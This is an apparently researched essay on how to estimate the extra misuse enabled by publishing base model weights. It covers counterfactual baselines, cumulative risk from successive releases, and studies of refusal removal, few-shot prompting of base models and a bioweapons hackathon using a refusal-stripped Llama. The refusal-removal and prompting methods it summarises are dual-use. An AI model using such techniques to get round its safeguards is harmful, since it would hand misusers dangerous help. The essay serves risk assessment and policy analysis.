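# Measuring how much extra misuse the release of base model weights makes possible

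## Base models, open weights and the meaning of uplift

A base model is a language model trained to predict text but not yet trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. Some developers let anyone download the weights of such models, which are the numbers that make up the model. A few people who download them may do harm they could not otherwise have done. Estimating the amount of this extra harm is a problem in program evaluation, the branch of social science that estimates a policy's effects by comparing the world with the policy to the world without it. The comparison is difficult here because a would-be misuser already has other tools, including search engines, company chatbots and open models with their safeguards removed.

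### What weights are and where they come from

Language models are neural networks, which pass data through many layers of connected units. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, so that its output improves. The finished weights are stored in ordinary computer files. The numbers a model learns are called parameters, and most of them are weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the blogger Simon Willison (2026) reported in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that it had 2.8 trillion parameters and was a 1.56-terabyte download. Anyone with those files, enough hardware and the right software can run the model without going through Moonshot.

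The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of evidence that governments initiated at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, describes how developers build a model in stages. The most expensive stage is pretraining, in which the model processes an immense body of text, and often images and audio, for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. With text, the model receives part of a passage and has to predict what comes next. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

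Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned much of what its training text contains but only continues text. Someone who types in a question may get an answer or more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet. Practiced users get around this by writing the start of a document that would naturally continue with what they want.

Developers then train the base model further, in a stage called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on examples, such as requests paired with good replies. In reinforcement learning, they reward some outputs and penalize others, based on human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on whether the answer passes a check. A model learns to follow instructions and to refuse requests during post-training. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from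 extra computing power at the time of use. Until somebody trains it further, a base model is therefore less restrained than its post-trained version and probably also less able on many tasks, and an estimate of misuse has to account for both differences.

A model without safety training may still have some built-in protection, because developers can filter much of the dangerous material out of the text before pretraining. According to Bengio and colleagues, removing harmful examples can be ten times more effective against later malicious retraining than defenses added after training, though it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities. Two base models of the same size could therefore differ considerably in how useful they are to a misuser.

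### Four things a misuser might have

A base model has no trained refusals to overcome, but getting useful output from it takes some skill, because the user has to prompt it carefully or train it further.

By "open model", most people mean safety-tuned open weights, which follow instructions as soon as someone loads them and refuse at least some harmful requests. Refusal-removed weights are usually the same files after someone has altered them, typically by further training, so that the model still follows instructions but no longer refuses. A misuser can alter the weights himself or look for a copy that someone else has altered.

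A closed model stays on its developer's machines. Customers send requests to a service that can filter both the requests and the model's responses, and the developer can cut off customers it catches doing harm.

Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through the service, and Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that this too can weaken a model's safety training. Most open-weight models are not "open source" in the usual sense, because their developers keep back the training data and code. This hardly matters for misuse, since the weights are enough to run and modify the model.

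The measured uplift from releasing base model weights can depend almost entirely on what they are compared with. They appear to help a criminal a lot compared with a closed model that refuses harmful requests and reports misuse, but they may add little compared with refusal-removed weights of similar quality, which already follow instructions.

### The five properties of open weights

Kapoor and colleagues call a model open if its weights are widely available, even when the developer attaches conditions such as a minimum age. They list five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones.

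Releasing a model's weights broadens access to it. Developers can restrict who may download the weights, but they struggle to enforce the restriction, as Meta found with its first LLaMA model in March 2023. Practical barriers remain, because a 1.56-terabyte file is far more than a home computer can handle, and running the model well takes expertise.

Releasing a model's weights makes it more customizable. People who have the weights can train the model further, including to remove its refusals. They can also compress it by storing its numbers less precisely, or prune parts of it.

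Users can run the model on their own hardware without sending any data back to the developer. This privacy is useful to hospitals and banks, and also to criminals.

Developers cannot recall model weights once they are released. They can ask hosting sites to take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a significant barrier to casual misusers, but existing copies survive and people can pass them directly to one another.

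By default, the developer does not monitor how people use the model. Kapoor and colleagues allow for one partial exception. Companies that specialize in hosting open models know which models their customers are running, and could work with developers on some form of oversight. That oversight would not cover someone who runs the model at home.

All five hold for any open weights, tuned or base. They explain why an open release differs from a closed one, but not what a developer adds by publishing the base version of a model whose tuned version is already public. Two of them also affect how researchers can measure harm. Nobody can recall the weights, so an estimate meant to guide the release decision has to be made beforehand. Nobody logs their use either, so researchers cannot simply count misuse afterward, as a company with a closed model can at least try to do. Much of the evidence therefore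 has to come from experiments.

### Who publishes base weights in 2026

Three prominent Chinese developers of open-weight models follow different practices.

DeepSeek publishes both base models and tuned ones. It released its V4 family on April 24, 2026, according to its *Transparency* page. By May, anyone could download DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, a base model with 1.6 trillion parameters, from the hosting site Hugging Face. DeepSeek's listing there also included the smaller V4-Flash-Base and the tuned versions of both models.

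Alibaba publishes base weights for at least part of its Qwen3.5 family. It describes Qwen3.5-9B-Base as "pre-trained only" and intends it for fine-tuning and research, "not direct interaction". It labels Qwen3.5-27B as post-trained. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, Alibaba also released the first open model in the series, which has 397 billion parameters, as a post-trained checkpoint.

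Moonshot AI's pages suggest that it has moved away from publishing base weights. Its *Kimi-K2* (2025) collection contains a base model from July 2025 along with tuned versions. In May 2026, the company listed only tuned models for the successors K2.5 and K2.6. The model card for its *Kimi K3* describes a tuned model whose reasoning mode is always on and mentions no base checkpoint, though this is weaker evidence than an announcement that the company was withholding one. By November, NVIDIA's catalog included a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, described as specialized for agentic coding, 3D modeling and finance.

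The label "base" does not establish what training a model has had, which researchers need to know before they attribute an effect to the absence of safety training. Alibaba trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the special markers that divide a chat into turns, to make later fine-tuning more efficient, so the model has had some exposure to the chat format. Its model card also gives the training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training", which contradicts the card's first line. The most likely explanation is that text was copied across the model family, since the base card and the card for the 27-billion-parameter model share at least one introductory passage word for word. One developer who needed a clean starting point asked the Qwen team on the model's Hugging Face page which stages of training the model had been through.

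Few people download the largest base models. In May 2026, Hugging Face showed 2.59 million downloads for the tuned DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 11,400 for its base version, a ratio of more than two hundred to one. For Kimi K2, the figures were 823,000 for one tuned version and 9,900 for the base. The small Qwen base model, which needs far less hardware, was downloaded about 430,000 times in a month. These counts don't show why people downloaded the models, and a single download is enough for someone who means harm. But they suggest that most users, given the choice, prefer a model that already follows instructions, and there is no obvious reason for misusers to be different.

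### What "uplift" means

Researchers who study misuse call the gain a person gets from a model "uplift", but they don't all use the word the same way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects the different usages. The research organization RAND has used the word for any increase in human performance from access to AI, which would include helping a nurse write better notes. The UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) used "uplift studies" for assessments of how bad actors might use AI to carry out harmful tasks in the real world. Anthropic uses the term much as the institute did, but focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI has used it for a change in scores from one version of a model to the next, which doesn't involve human performance.

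Uplift modeling is an older statistical technique used in marketing. A shop that mails coupons wants to send them to customers who will buy because of the coupon, and to skip those who would have bought anyway. Uplift modeling uses data, usually from an experiment, to predict which customers belong in each group.

A little notation shows how these usages relate. Let Y(1) be a person's result on a task with access to the model, and Y(0) the same person's result with some stated alternative, such as a search engine. The difference is

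Y(1) − Y(0).

RAND's sense of uplift and the safety sense both refer to this difference, but they differ in which tasks they cover. The marketing statistic is the average difference among people who share certain characteristics. Nobody can observe both results for one person at the same moment, so a study has to estimate an average over a group. That average can mislead, because it may be close to zero even when a few people gain a great deal, and with misuse those few may be the ones who matter.

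Here, uplift means the change that access to a model causes in what a person can achieve, measured against a stated alternative. It can be positive, zero or negative. The people and tasks of interest are those that could lead to serious harm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends the term "treatment effect" instead, because "uplift" presupposes an improvement. The objection is fair, since a model that misleads a novice for a week has made him less capable, and a study should be able to detect that. But "uplift" is now standard in work on misuse, and allowing negative values deals with most of the problem.

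Uplift measures how much a model helps people attempting a task. Marginal risk is the expected harm to society with a release minus the expected harm without it. Estimating marginal risk from uplift also requires knowing how many people would attempt misuse and how much damage a success would do.

Uplift here means how much more some people could achieve toward a harmful end because a developer published a set of base weights, compared with what they could achieve using everything else available to them. Suppose a man who writes no Danish wants to defraud the customers of a Danish bank, and has a week to produce an email that Danish readers cannot tell from the bank's own. To use invented figures, translation software and the open models already on the internet would give him a 30 percent chance of producing one, and a newly published base model would raise that chance to 35 percent. The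 uplift is five percentage points, even if he uses the base model for every word of the email, because about 30 of every 35 successes would have happened without it.

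## The counterfactual: which world a release is compared with

The five percentage points in the Danish example apply to one man with one week. A developer deciding whether to publish base weights needs the same comparison for everyone who might misuse them, measured in harm done rather than emails written.

### Marginal risk as a difference between two worlds

Let w be the model that a developer may release, and let A be everything already available to people who would misuse it. The marginal risk of the release is

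M(w | A) = E[harm | A and w available] − E[harm | A available].

The vertical bar means "given". A includes other language models, open and closed, as well as search engines, textbooks, ordinary software and accomplices for hire. Harm must be measured in a specific unit over a set period, such as money lost to fraud in the two years after the release. E is the expected value, the sum of the harm in each possible outcome multiplied by that outcome's probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people comes to ten expected deaths, so rare catastrophes and steady small harms can go into the same sum.

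The two worlds are identical up to the day of the release. After that, they can differ in any way that results from the release, including ways that reduce harm. If security teams use w to fix flaws before criminals find them, M may be negative.

M is an absolute amount. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains why a percentage would mislead: a 5 percent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent increase in deaths from shark attacks.

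Researchers can observe fraud losses with the release or without it, but never both. They face the same problem when they study a treatment's effect on one person, but there they can compare the averages of a treated and an untreated group. They can't do that with a release, because weights that anyone can download become available in every country at once, leaving no unaffected group. Comparing fraud before and after the release doesn't help much either, because in the meantime other models come out, criminals learn and banks change their checks.

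Analysts therefore have to construct at least one of the two worlds from separate estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes breaking an attack into a scenario with several parameters. The analyst first estimates each parameter for a world in which nobody uses language models, drawing on historical frequencies, incident reports and expert reviewers, and then estimates how much risk the use of language models adds. This bases the estimate of the unobserved world on real events, but anyone releasing a new model today releases it into a world where people already use language models.

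### Six steps for building the estimate

Kapoor and colleagues developed a procedure for open models by adapting threat modeling, which security engineers use to work out who might attack a system and how.

The analyst first specifies one kind of misuse, the people who would attempt it and the resources they have. A lone hacker and a state agency need separate analyses. The second step is to estimate how much of this harm already happens without open models, and the third is to identify the defenses that already limit it, such as spam filters and laws against distributing abuse imagery. These three steps describe the world without the release. Fourth, the analyst looks for evidence that open models add to the harm. A model that repeats what Wikipedia has on a pathogen adds little, and so does one that writes phishing emails that existing filters catch. The fifth step is to consider how hard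 it would be to defend against the added harm, since defenders will respond and may use open models themselves. The sixth is to state the uncertainties and assumptions, for example about how fast the cost of running a model will fall.

When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published analyses against these steps, they found six incomplete. The analyses of phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons offered no evidence of marginal risk, while those of voice-cloning scams, non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material offered at least some. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the incomplete studies were not enough, on their own, to show that open models had made society less safe, but they did not call the studies wrong.

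They also worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers had long had free tools for this, there was no known case of an attacker succeeding with an open model, and defenders could run the same searches. They judged the marginal risk considerable for digitally altered intimate images. Photo editing had made such pictures possible for years, but open image models could be adapted to a specific person and then used by people with no particular skill. Some of these models ran on a phone, and there were already victims.

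The conclusion about vulnerabilities dates from February 2024 and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues reported growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in real cyberattacks, though they were not using only open models. The method still works, but the conclusion needs to be re-examined.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure provides no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release, and that it covers only kinds of harm that somebody has already thought of.

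### The US government's use of the idea in 2024

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for a government report on powerful models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, was responsible for the report. Most commenters, including Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and several civil society groups, urged it to focus on marginal risk.

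NTIA's *Background* chapter counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. The risk had to be greater for models with open weights than for comparable closed models, greater than the risk from smaller AI models and other technology such as search engines, and additional to the risk from weights that people could already download.

A risk had to pass all three comparisons, a stricter standard than any one of them alone. A model that helped criminals far more than a search engine did, but no more than last year's open models, would have had no marginal risk under this definition. NTIA recognized this danger and added that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one.

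NTIA's *Public Safety* chapter found that no model then available, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. It described the marginal risk of cyberattacks as unclear, with a near-term increase most likely in phishing and similar deception. NTIA (2024) recommended on July 30, 2024 that the government monitor the risks but not restrict the open weights then available.

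These findings are now dated, but one difficulty NTIA described remains. Researchers mostly study models already released, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model may arrive only after it is out. The overview chapter of NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* called quantifying marginal risk "extremely difficult" and proposed watching closed models as an early warning, because open ones tend to match them within months or years. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the gap at less than a year. Tests of a leading closed model therefore roughly indicate what an open model may be able to do a year later, but not what else will be available by then. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as unclear how much counterfactual risk open-weight models pose compared with closed ones.

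### How the comparator changes the answer

The Danish fraud shows how much the result depends on the choice of A. Suppose the new base model gives the man a 35 percent chance of producing a convincing email, whatever other tools he has. All the figures are invented.

| What he has without the base model | His chance without it | Uplift from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Web search and translation software only | 12% | 23 points |
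| The same, plus closed models with working safeguards | 18% | 17 points |
| The same, plus existing open models | 30% | 5 points |
| The same, plus the new model in safety-tuned form | 34% | 1 point |

All four numbers can be correct at once, because each compares the release with a different alternative. The comparison with web search measures how much language models have changed what a fraudster can do, and most of that change happened before this release. The comparison with closed models isolates the effect of openness by assuming that nobody had ever published weights. If fraudsters can get past the safeguards on those closed models, the 18 percent is too low and the uplift estimate is too high. For this reason, Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, and want analysts to examine how well its safeguards work.

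A developer that has published nothing yet and is considering only the base version should use the comparison with existing open models. If a developer publishes base and tuned versions of the same model, as DeepSeek does, and has already decided to release the tuned version, then A includes that version, and the base version's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond the tuned version's. The one-point figure in the table assumes that people can easily remove the tuned model's refusals. If they couldn't, the figure would be larger.

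Adding something to A usually lowers the marginal risk, but it can also raise it. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, note that two models with different strengths may do more harm together than either could alone. A base model might be of little use to a fraudster until he has a tuned model to write training examples for it.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, it deliberately trained them for harmful tasks to see how dangerous someone else could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares the result with models that people could already use, including the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI gave this difference more weight than in earlier releases because a developer can do so little once the weights are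 out. It concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, and released it. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that the baseline for such a comparison changes over time. If OpenAI had run the same tests a year earlier, before those three open models came out, gpt-oss would have looked much more dangerous.

### Small increments that add up

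Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases from successive releases can compound into a large one, even when each seems acceptable. Comparing each release only with the one before can hide this growth, because every release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

Suppose that misuse causes 100 units of harm a year, and that ten developers release models one after another. Each release raises harm by 5 percent of whatever it was just before. After all ten, harm stands at

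100 × 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 163,

an increase of 63 percent. The first release adds 5 units and the tenth almost 8, yet every developer can truthfully report an increase of 5 percent.

Measuring each release against the world just before it is sound here, because the ten increments add up exactly to the total of 63 units. The decision rule is at fault, because it allows any release that adds no more than 5 percent, regardless of the total. The constant 5 percent is also an assumption, and the real increments might shrink as defenses adapt or as the supply of willing criminals runs out.

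The rule also favors small steps. A model that would raise harm by 10.25 percent fails the test, but two successive releases that each raise it by 5 percent pass and produce the same total increase. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* makes this complaint and adds that harm rises faster when more companies release models, since ten companies that each add 1 percent in a month together add about 10 percent.

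The problem is worse when two models can replace each other. Suppose two developers release equivalent models on the same day, that either model alone would raise harm from 100 to 110 units, and that having both is no worse than having one. Call the models u and v. Then

M(u | A and v) = 0 and M(v | A and u) = 0,

but M(u and v | A) = 10.

Each developer can correctly show that withholding its own model would have changed nothing, yet the two releases together caused 10 units of harm. When each developer takes the other's release for granted, both increments are zero, so unlike the ten small steps, they do not add up to the total. Measuring each model against A alone gives 10 plus 10, which is twice the total. The increments are zero only if misusers know about both models and can switch between them easily.

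A commenter on *marginal risk is bs* gives a less extreme case. Three developers each have an 80 percent chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and whichever does so first has a 90 percent chance of failing to make it safe. The risk of catastrophe is 72 percent with one developer, 86.4 percent with two and 89.3 percent with three. The third developer adds less than three percentage points, although it is as dangerous as the first.

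Courts have faced the same problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to make him ill. Each mine's owner can argue that precautions at that mine alone would not have prevented the illness. Some legal systems hold all five owners liable anyway, setting aside the usual "but-for" test, under which a defendant caused a harm only if it would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. Marginal risk is also a but-for test, so it can miss a release's contribution to harm when other sources would have been enough to cause it.

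Even a single developer can overlook the extra misuse that releasing base weights makes possible. If it assesses the base version as though the tuned version were already released, and the tuned version as though the base version were already released, both may appear to add almost nothing.

Competition gives companies a reason to use the argument. Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It could do so only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk and OpenAI stayed more protective than the rival. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies know enough about one another's models to make such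 judgments, and fear that the least careful developer would set the standard. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises the related concern that if companies count models their rivals are only expected to release, every company might act recklessly in part because it expects the others to.

### Three ways to keep track of the total

One remedy is to fix the baseline at a date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline such as the technology of 2023 with one that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* that in mid-2025 Anthropic compared a model's risk before safeguards with a fixed 2023 baseline, while Microsoft included existing open-weight models in its baseline.

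Comparing releases with a fixed date works well for the two equivalent models. Each adds 10 units to the world of 2023, so neither developer can excuse its release by pointing to the other's. For the ten successive releases, the result depends on how the models relate. If the tenth can do everything the other nine can and slightly more, comparing it with 2023 shows the whole 63 percent increase. If each model helps with a different crime, the same comparison shows only about 5 percent and misses the accumulated increase.

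A fixed baseline also does not measure what would change if a developer withheld the model, which is what the developer most needs to know. Much of what a new model can do beyond the technology of 2023 is already available elsewhere, and would remain available if the model were withheld. The Frontier Model Forum adds that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, and that a developer who is alone in keeping to an old standard may lose ground to less careful rivals.

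Analysts can instead judge releases in groups, comparing the world with all of them to the world with none. This gives the right total in both examples, but it is hard to do in practice. Rival developers don't know one another's plans, nobody has the authority to approve or refuse a year's releases together, and by the time the last model is ready, the first can't be recalled. A weaker version is more realistic. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, recommends that developers periodically review whether the cumulative growth in capabilities calls for a different release threshold.

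These obstacles largely disappear within one model family. The same developer has both the base and tuned versions and decides whether to release each, so it can first estimate how much extra misuse the two would make possible together, and then how much the base version would add to what the tuned one makes possible alone.

The third remedy is an absolute ceiling on total expected harm with the release, however little the latest release adds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a similar US aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. With a ceiling of 150 units, the first eight of the ten successive releases would pass, bringing expected harm to 148, but the ninth would not. A ceiling of 105 would stop both of the equivalent models.

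A ceiling works badly on its own. Once the total exceeds it, the ceiling blocks every further release, including those that add nothing, without bringing the total down. It also favors whoever publishes first, since later developers cannot make releases that earlier ones were free to make. Adding a marginal test can at least identify which refusals would make a difference. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that comparing a new model with existing ones can be useful, but that decisions about open weights should not depend on that comparison alone either.

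Estimating total risk is the larger difficulty. Williams and colleagues note that absolute risk is harder to measure than a difference in risk, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances. Developers therefore tend to set limits on what a model can do, as a stand-in for limits on harm. Tse and colleagues combine such limits with a marginal test. They would suspend the release of any model that crosses a "red line" in areas such as cyberattacks or biological threats, judging its abilities by what a well-resourced misuser could get out of the weights after further training. Separately, they would base the amount of testing on how the model compares with the best closed models, with the most testing for models that exceed them and much less for models well below.

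The red line does not move when a competitor releases a more dangerous model, which is its main advantage over a purely marginal test. But it limits each model separately, so developers could still release any number of models just below it. The lighter testing for models "well below the frontier" relies on a moving baseline, because a model two years behind the best closed one is more capable every year. If a tuned model that has crossed the line is already public, the rule would still block the release of its base version, even where the base version adds almost nothing to the harm people can do.

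## What base weights offer a misuser that safety-tuned weights do not

Once a tuned model is public, releasing its base version can add to misuse in two ways. First, misusers don't have to remove the tuned model's refusals, though this matters little where refusals are easy to remove. Second, the base version may be more capable at what they want to do. Which version is more capable depends on the task, and for tasks that take many steps it is probably the tuned one.

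### Splitting the difference

Consider one misuser with one task and a fixed budget of time and money. S(base) is his chance of success if he starts from the base weights. S(tuned) is his chance if he starts from the safety-tuned weights and has to deal with the refusals himself. S(free) is the chance he would have if somebody handed him a good refusal-removed copy of the tuned model for nothing. Then

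S(base) − S(tuned) = [S(free) − S(tuned)] + [S(base) − S(free)].

The equation always holds, because S(free) cancels out. The first bracket is how much having to remove the refusals himself lowers the misuser's chance of success, through the money and hours he spends, the risk that he fails, and any damage he does to the model. It can't fall below zero, since a free copy is at least as good as one he has to make. The second bracket is the difference in capability between the base model and the refusal-removed one, and it can be positive or negative.

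In the Danish example, the fraudster had a 34 percent chance with the tuned model and a 35 percent chance with the base model. Suppose that a free copy of the tuned model with refusals removed would give him a 37 percent chance. The need to remove refusals then lowers his chance with the tuned model by three points, while the base model's lower capability lowers his chance by two, so he does one point better with the base model. If someone posts such a copy online, he has no reason to download the base weights.

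When the capability difference is negative, the base release adds little or nothing for a misuser, unless he finds a way to use both versions together. The release does not protect against misuse, because he can ignore a model that is worse for his purposes.

### What it costs to remove refusals

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, published software that removes a model's refusals and tests the model before and after. They removed refusals either by briefly training the model on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers or by editing the weights directly, without training. They tried both methods on Meta's Llama 3 models and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models.

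They measured knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of harmless questions on subjects close to weapons work. Models rarely refuse such questions. To measure compliance, they gave each model a separate set of openly harmful requests, including 283 on biology, and had an automated grader judge whether it complied. They multiplied WMDP accuracy by compliance to get a rough score for "effective dangerous capabilities". The safety gap is the rise in this score when the safeguards are removed. They also had another AI model grade answers to 100 harmless trivia questions, to check whether removing the safeguards had damaged the model.

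These are the biology results for Llama 3, before and after training on the 51 examples. The products come from the rounded figures.

| Parameters | Accuracy | Compliance | Accuracy × compliance | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57% → 57% | 2% → 58% | 0.01 → 0.33 | 80% → 58% |
| 3 billion | 66% → 67% | 3% → 70% | 0.02 → 0.47 | 89% → 74% |
| 8 billion | 73% → 73% | 0% → 73% | 0.00 → 0.53 | 93% → 70% |
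| 70 billion | 82% → 82% | 18% → 78% | 0.15 → 0.64 | 97% → 84% |
| 405 billion | 85% → 85% | 3% → 80% | 0.03 → 0.68 | 97% → 92% |

Accuracy hardly changed, so Meta's safety training had made the models less likely to comply without removing their knowledge. The gap roughly doubles from the smallest model to the largest, but it dips at 70 billion parameters because that model already complied with 18 percent of the requests.

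Training on the harmful examples made the models noticeably worse at answering ordinary questions, but editing the weights did not. Editing raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama's compliance to 99 percent and left its answer quality within a point of the original. The largest Qwen2.5 model's compliance rose from 21 to 98 percent with no measured loss of quality. For models like these, S(tuned) is close to S(free) for anyone with suitable hardware and some competence.

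Very large models are harder to alter. Dombrowski and colleagues had eight H100 processors, and needed a separate setup with a compressed model to retrain the 405-billion-parameter Llama. They never managed to make a good edited version of it. Altering a model with trillions of parameters would cost more, but only one person has to pay, since anybody can copy the result. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that people have tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable safeguards.

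If developers could build refusals that survive retraining, removing them would be hard, and publishing the base weights alongside such a model would let misusers avoid that protection. Researchers have proposed safeguards of this kind, but others have generally been able to undo them with modest effort.

The product of accuracy and compliance is a crude score. A model that knew nothing and complied with everything would get 0.25, because guessing gets a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right. The score also does not measure the quality of the answers to the harmful requests, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that it may overstate what the models can do.

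They also didn't test a base model. The "Base Model" column in their results lists the instruction-tuned models they started from. The safety gap is therefore evidence about how hard it is to remove safety tuning, not about how the capabilities of base and safety-tuned models differ. A developer could run the same tests on its pretrained checkpoint. The knowledge test would work unchanged, because it only compares the probabilities the model gives to the four answer letters. The compliance test would be harder to score, because a base model might continue a harmful question with three more questions, which is neither complying nor refusing.

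### The 2023 hackathon and its "Base" model

The word "base" causes worse confusion in an often-cited study of open weights and biological weapons. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access...* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes a hackathon at MIT where 17 people posed as bioterrorists. Their knowledge of biology ranged from none to graduate work in synthetic biology. They had one to three hours to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus, which the organizers chose because existing immunity makes a new pandemic from it unlikely.

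Each participant typed requests into two versions of Meta's Llama-2-70B, called "Base" and "Spicy", and could also search the web. "Spicy" was Spicyboros, a public version that outside developers had tuned to answer anything. The organizers trained it further on virology papers, which made no appreciable difference. Despite its name, "Base" was the chat-tuned version, according to Gopal and colleagues' description of their design. This fits its behavior, since it refused almost every openly malicious request. The hackathon therefore compared a safety-tuned model with one whose refusals had been removed, and nobody there used a model that had only been pretrained, which is what a base release provides.

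No participant gathered everything needed to obtain the virus, though one came very close. All but one found "Spicy" much more helpful. According to the organizers' own tests, Spicy could take a user through the easiest route in about 30 minutes if the user could spot its mistakes.

These results cannot give an estimate of uplift, because nobody attempted the task with the web alone. The organizers observed what people achieved with the models, Y(1), but had no group from which to estimate what they would have achieved without them, Y(0). If people with only a search engine would have got equally far in three hours, the uplift was zero. It may even have been negative, since the models invented citations and facts, and participants lost considerable time to these errors. The design also doesn't cleanly separate the effects of the two models, because everyone used both and could build on an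 answer from one when questioning the other.

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn reviewed the biological-risk citations in a policy paper on open models and argued in *Propaganda or Science* (2023) that much of the case rested on a single "experiment" without a control group. Other readers made the same complaint about the hackathon, and one predicted that web search would turn out to help more than the models did.

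Gopal and colleagues anticipated part of this. They wrote that they were not claiming the information was unavailable elsewhere, only that language models make it easier to find and understand, and that ease affects what people attempt. This is a plausible claim about uplift, and a web-only group would have tested it by showing how far and how fast people got without a model. The team had discussed including such a group beforehand and decided against it. One member later agreed that having one would have made the study substantially more rigorous.

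The study's most useful number for assessing a base release is the roughly $200 it cost to create Spicyboros. Renting enough computing power to train Llama-2-70B from scratch would have cost an individual roughly $3 million to $6 million. If Meta had published only the chat-tuned weights, a misuser would have needed $200 and some expertise to remove the refusals, and neither once Spicyboros was online.

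### What a base model can do from a prompt

Base models need no such treatment, but they are awkward to use. In *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether this awkwardness prevents misuse. They used five base models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, three from Meta's Llama 2 family and one each from the Chinese Baichuan2 and InternLM families. They gave each model 240 malicious requests, spread evenly over eight categories such as fraud, malware and physical harm.

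The researchers prompted the base models in several ways, including with the request alone and with a few sample questions and detailed answers before it. For comparison, they trained the chat version of each model on harmful material until it would comply. GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 on relevance, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and detail.

| Model | Base, bare request | Base, with sample answers | Chat version, maliciously tuned |
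|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 3.05 | 4.30 | 3.93 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 2.83 | 4.15 | 3.75 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 3.13 | 4.20 | 3.70 |
| Baichuan2, 7 billion | 2.24 | 3.80 | 3.54 |
| InternLM, 7 billion | 2.59 | 3.99 | 2.96 |

All five base models, when given a few pages of suitable examples in the prompt, scored higher on average than their maliciously tuned counterparts, without further training. These results support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the difficulty of instructing base models is not a safeguard.

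The results do not establish that base models are more useful to a misuser than tuned ones. The base models received detailed sample answers to imitate, while the tuned models received only the request, and two of the five scores rise with depth and detail. When Wang and colleagues replaced the detailed samples with simple ones, the average scores for the two smaller Llama base models fell to 3.75 and 3.67, slightly below those of their tuned counterparts. A fair comparison would have given both kinds of model the same prompt.

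The average is also a poor measure of harm. Under another prompt, designed to make base models behave like well-mannered assistants, the largest Llama model scored 1.22 for relevance, so it mostly refused or missed the point. It still averaged 3.29 because its responses were clear and accurate. With the bare request, the same model scored 3.55 for relevance but had a lower average.

Most importantly, producing harmful text is different from succeeding at a harmful task. A plan for a fraud can score 4.3 and still fail at the second step. Nobody tried to follow the models' instructions, had a specialist check them, or compared them with what a web search would have found.

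A base model is also at the least disadvantage when the task is to write a single piece of text. Breaking into a computer network, by contrast, may take dozens of steps, in which the model has to run programs, read the results, correct its mistakes and keep to the goal. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, so a base model should know much of what its tuned version knows. But models now gain much of their skill at following instructions and acting as agents in post-training, and that skill should largely remain after someone removes the tuned model's refusals.

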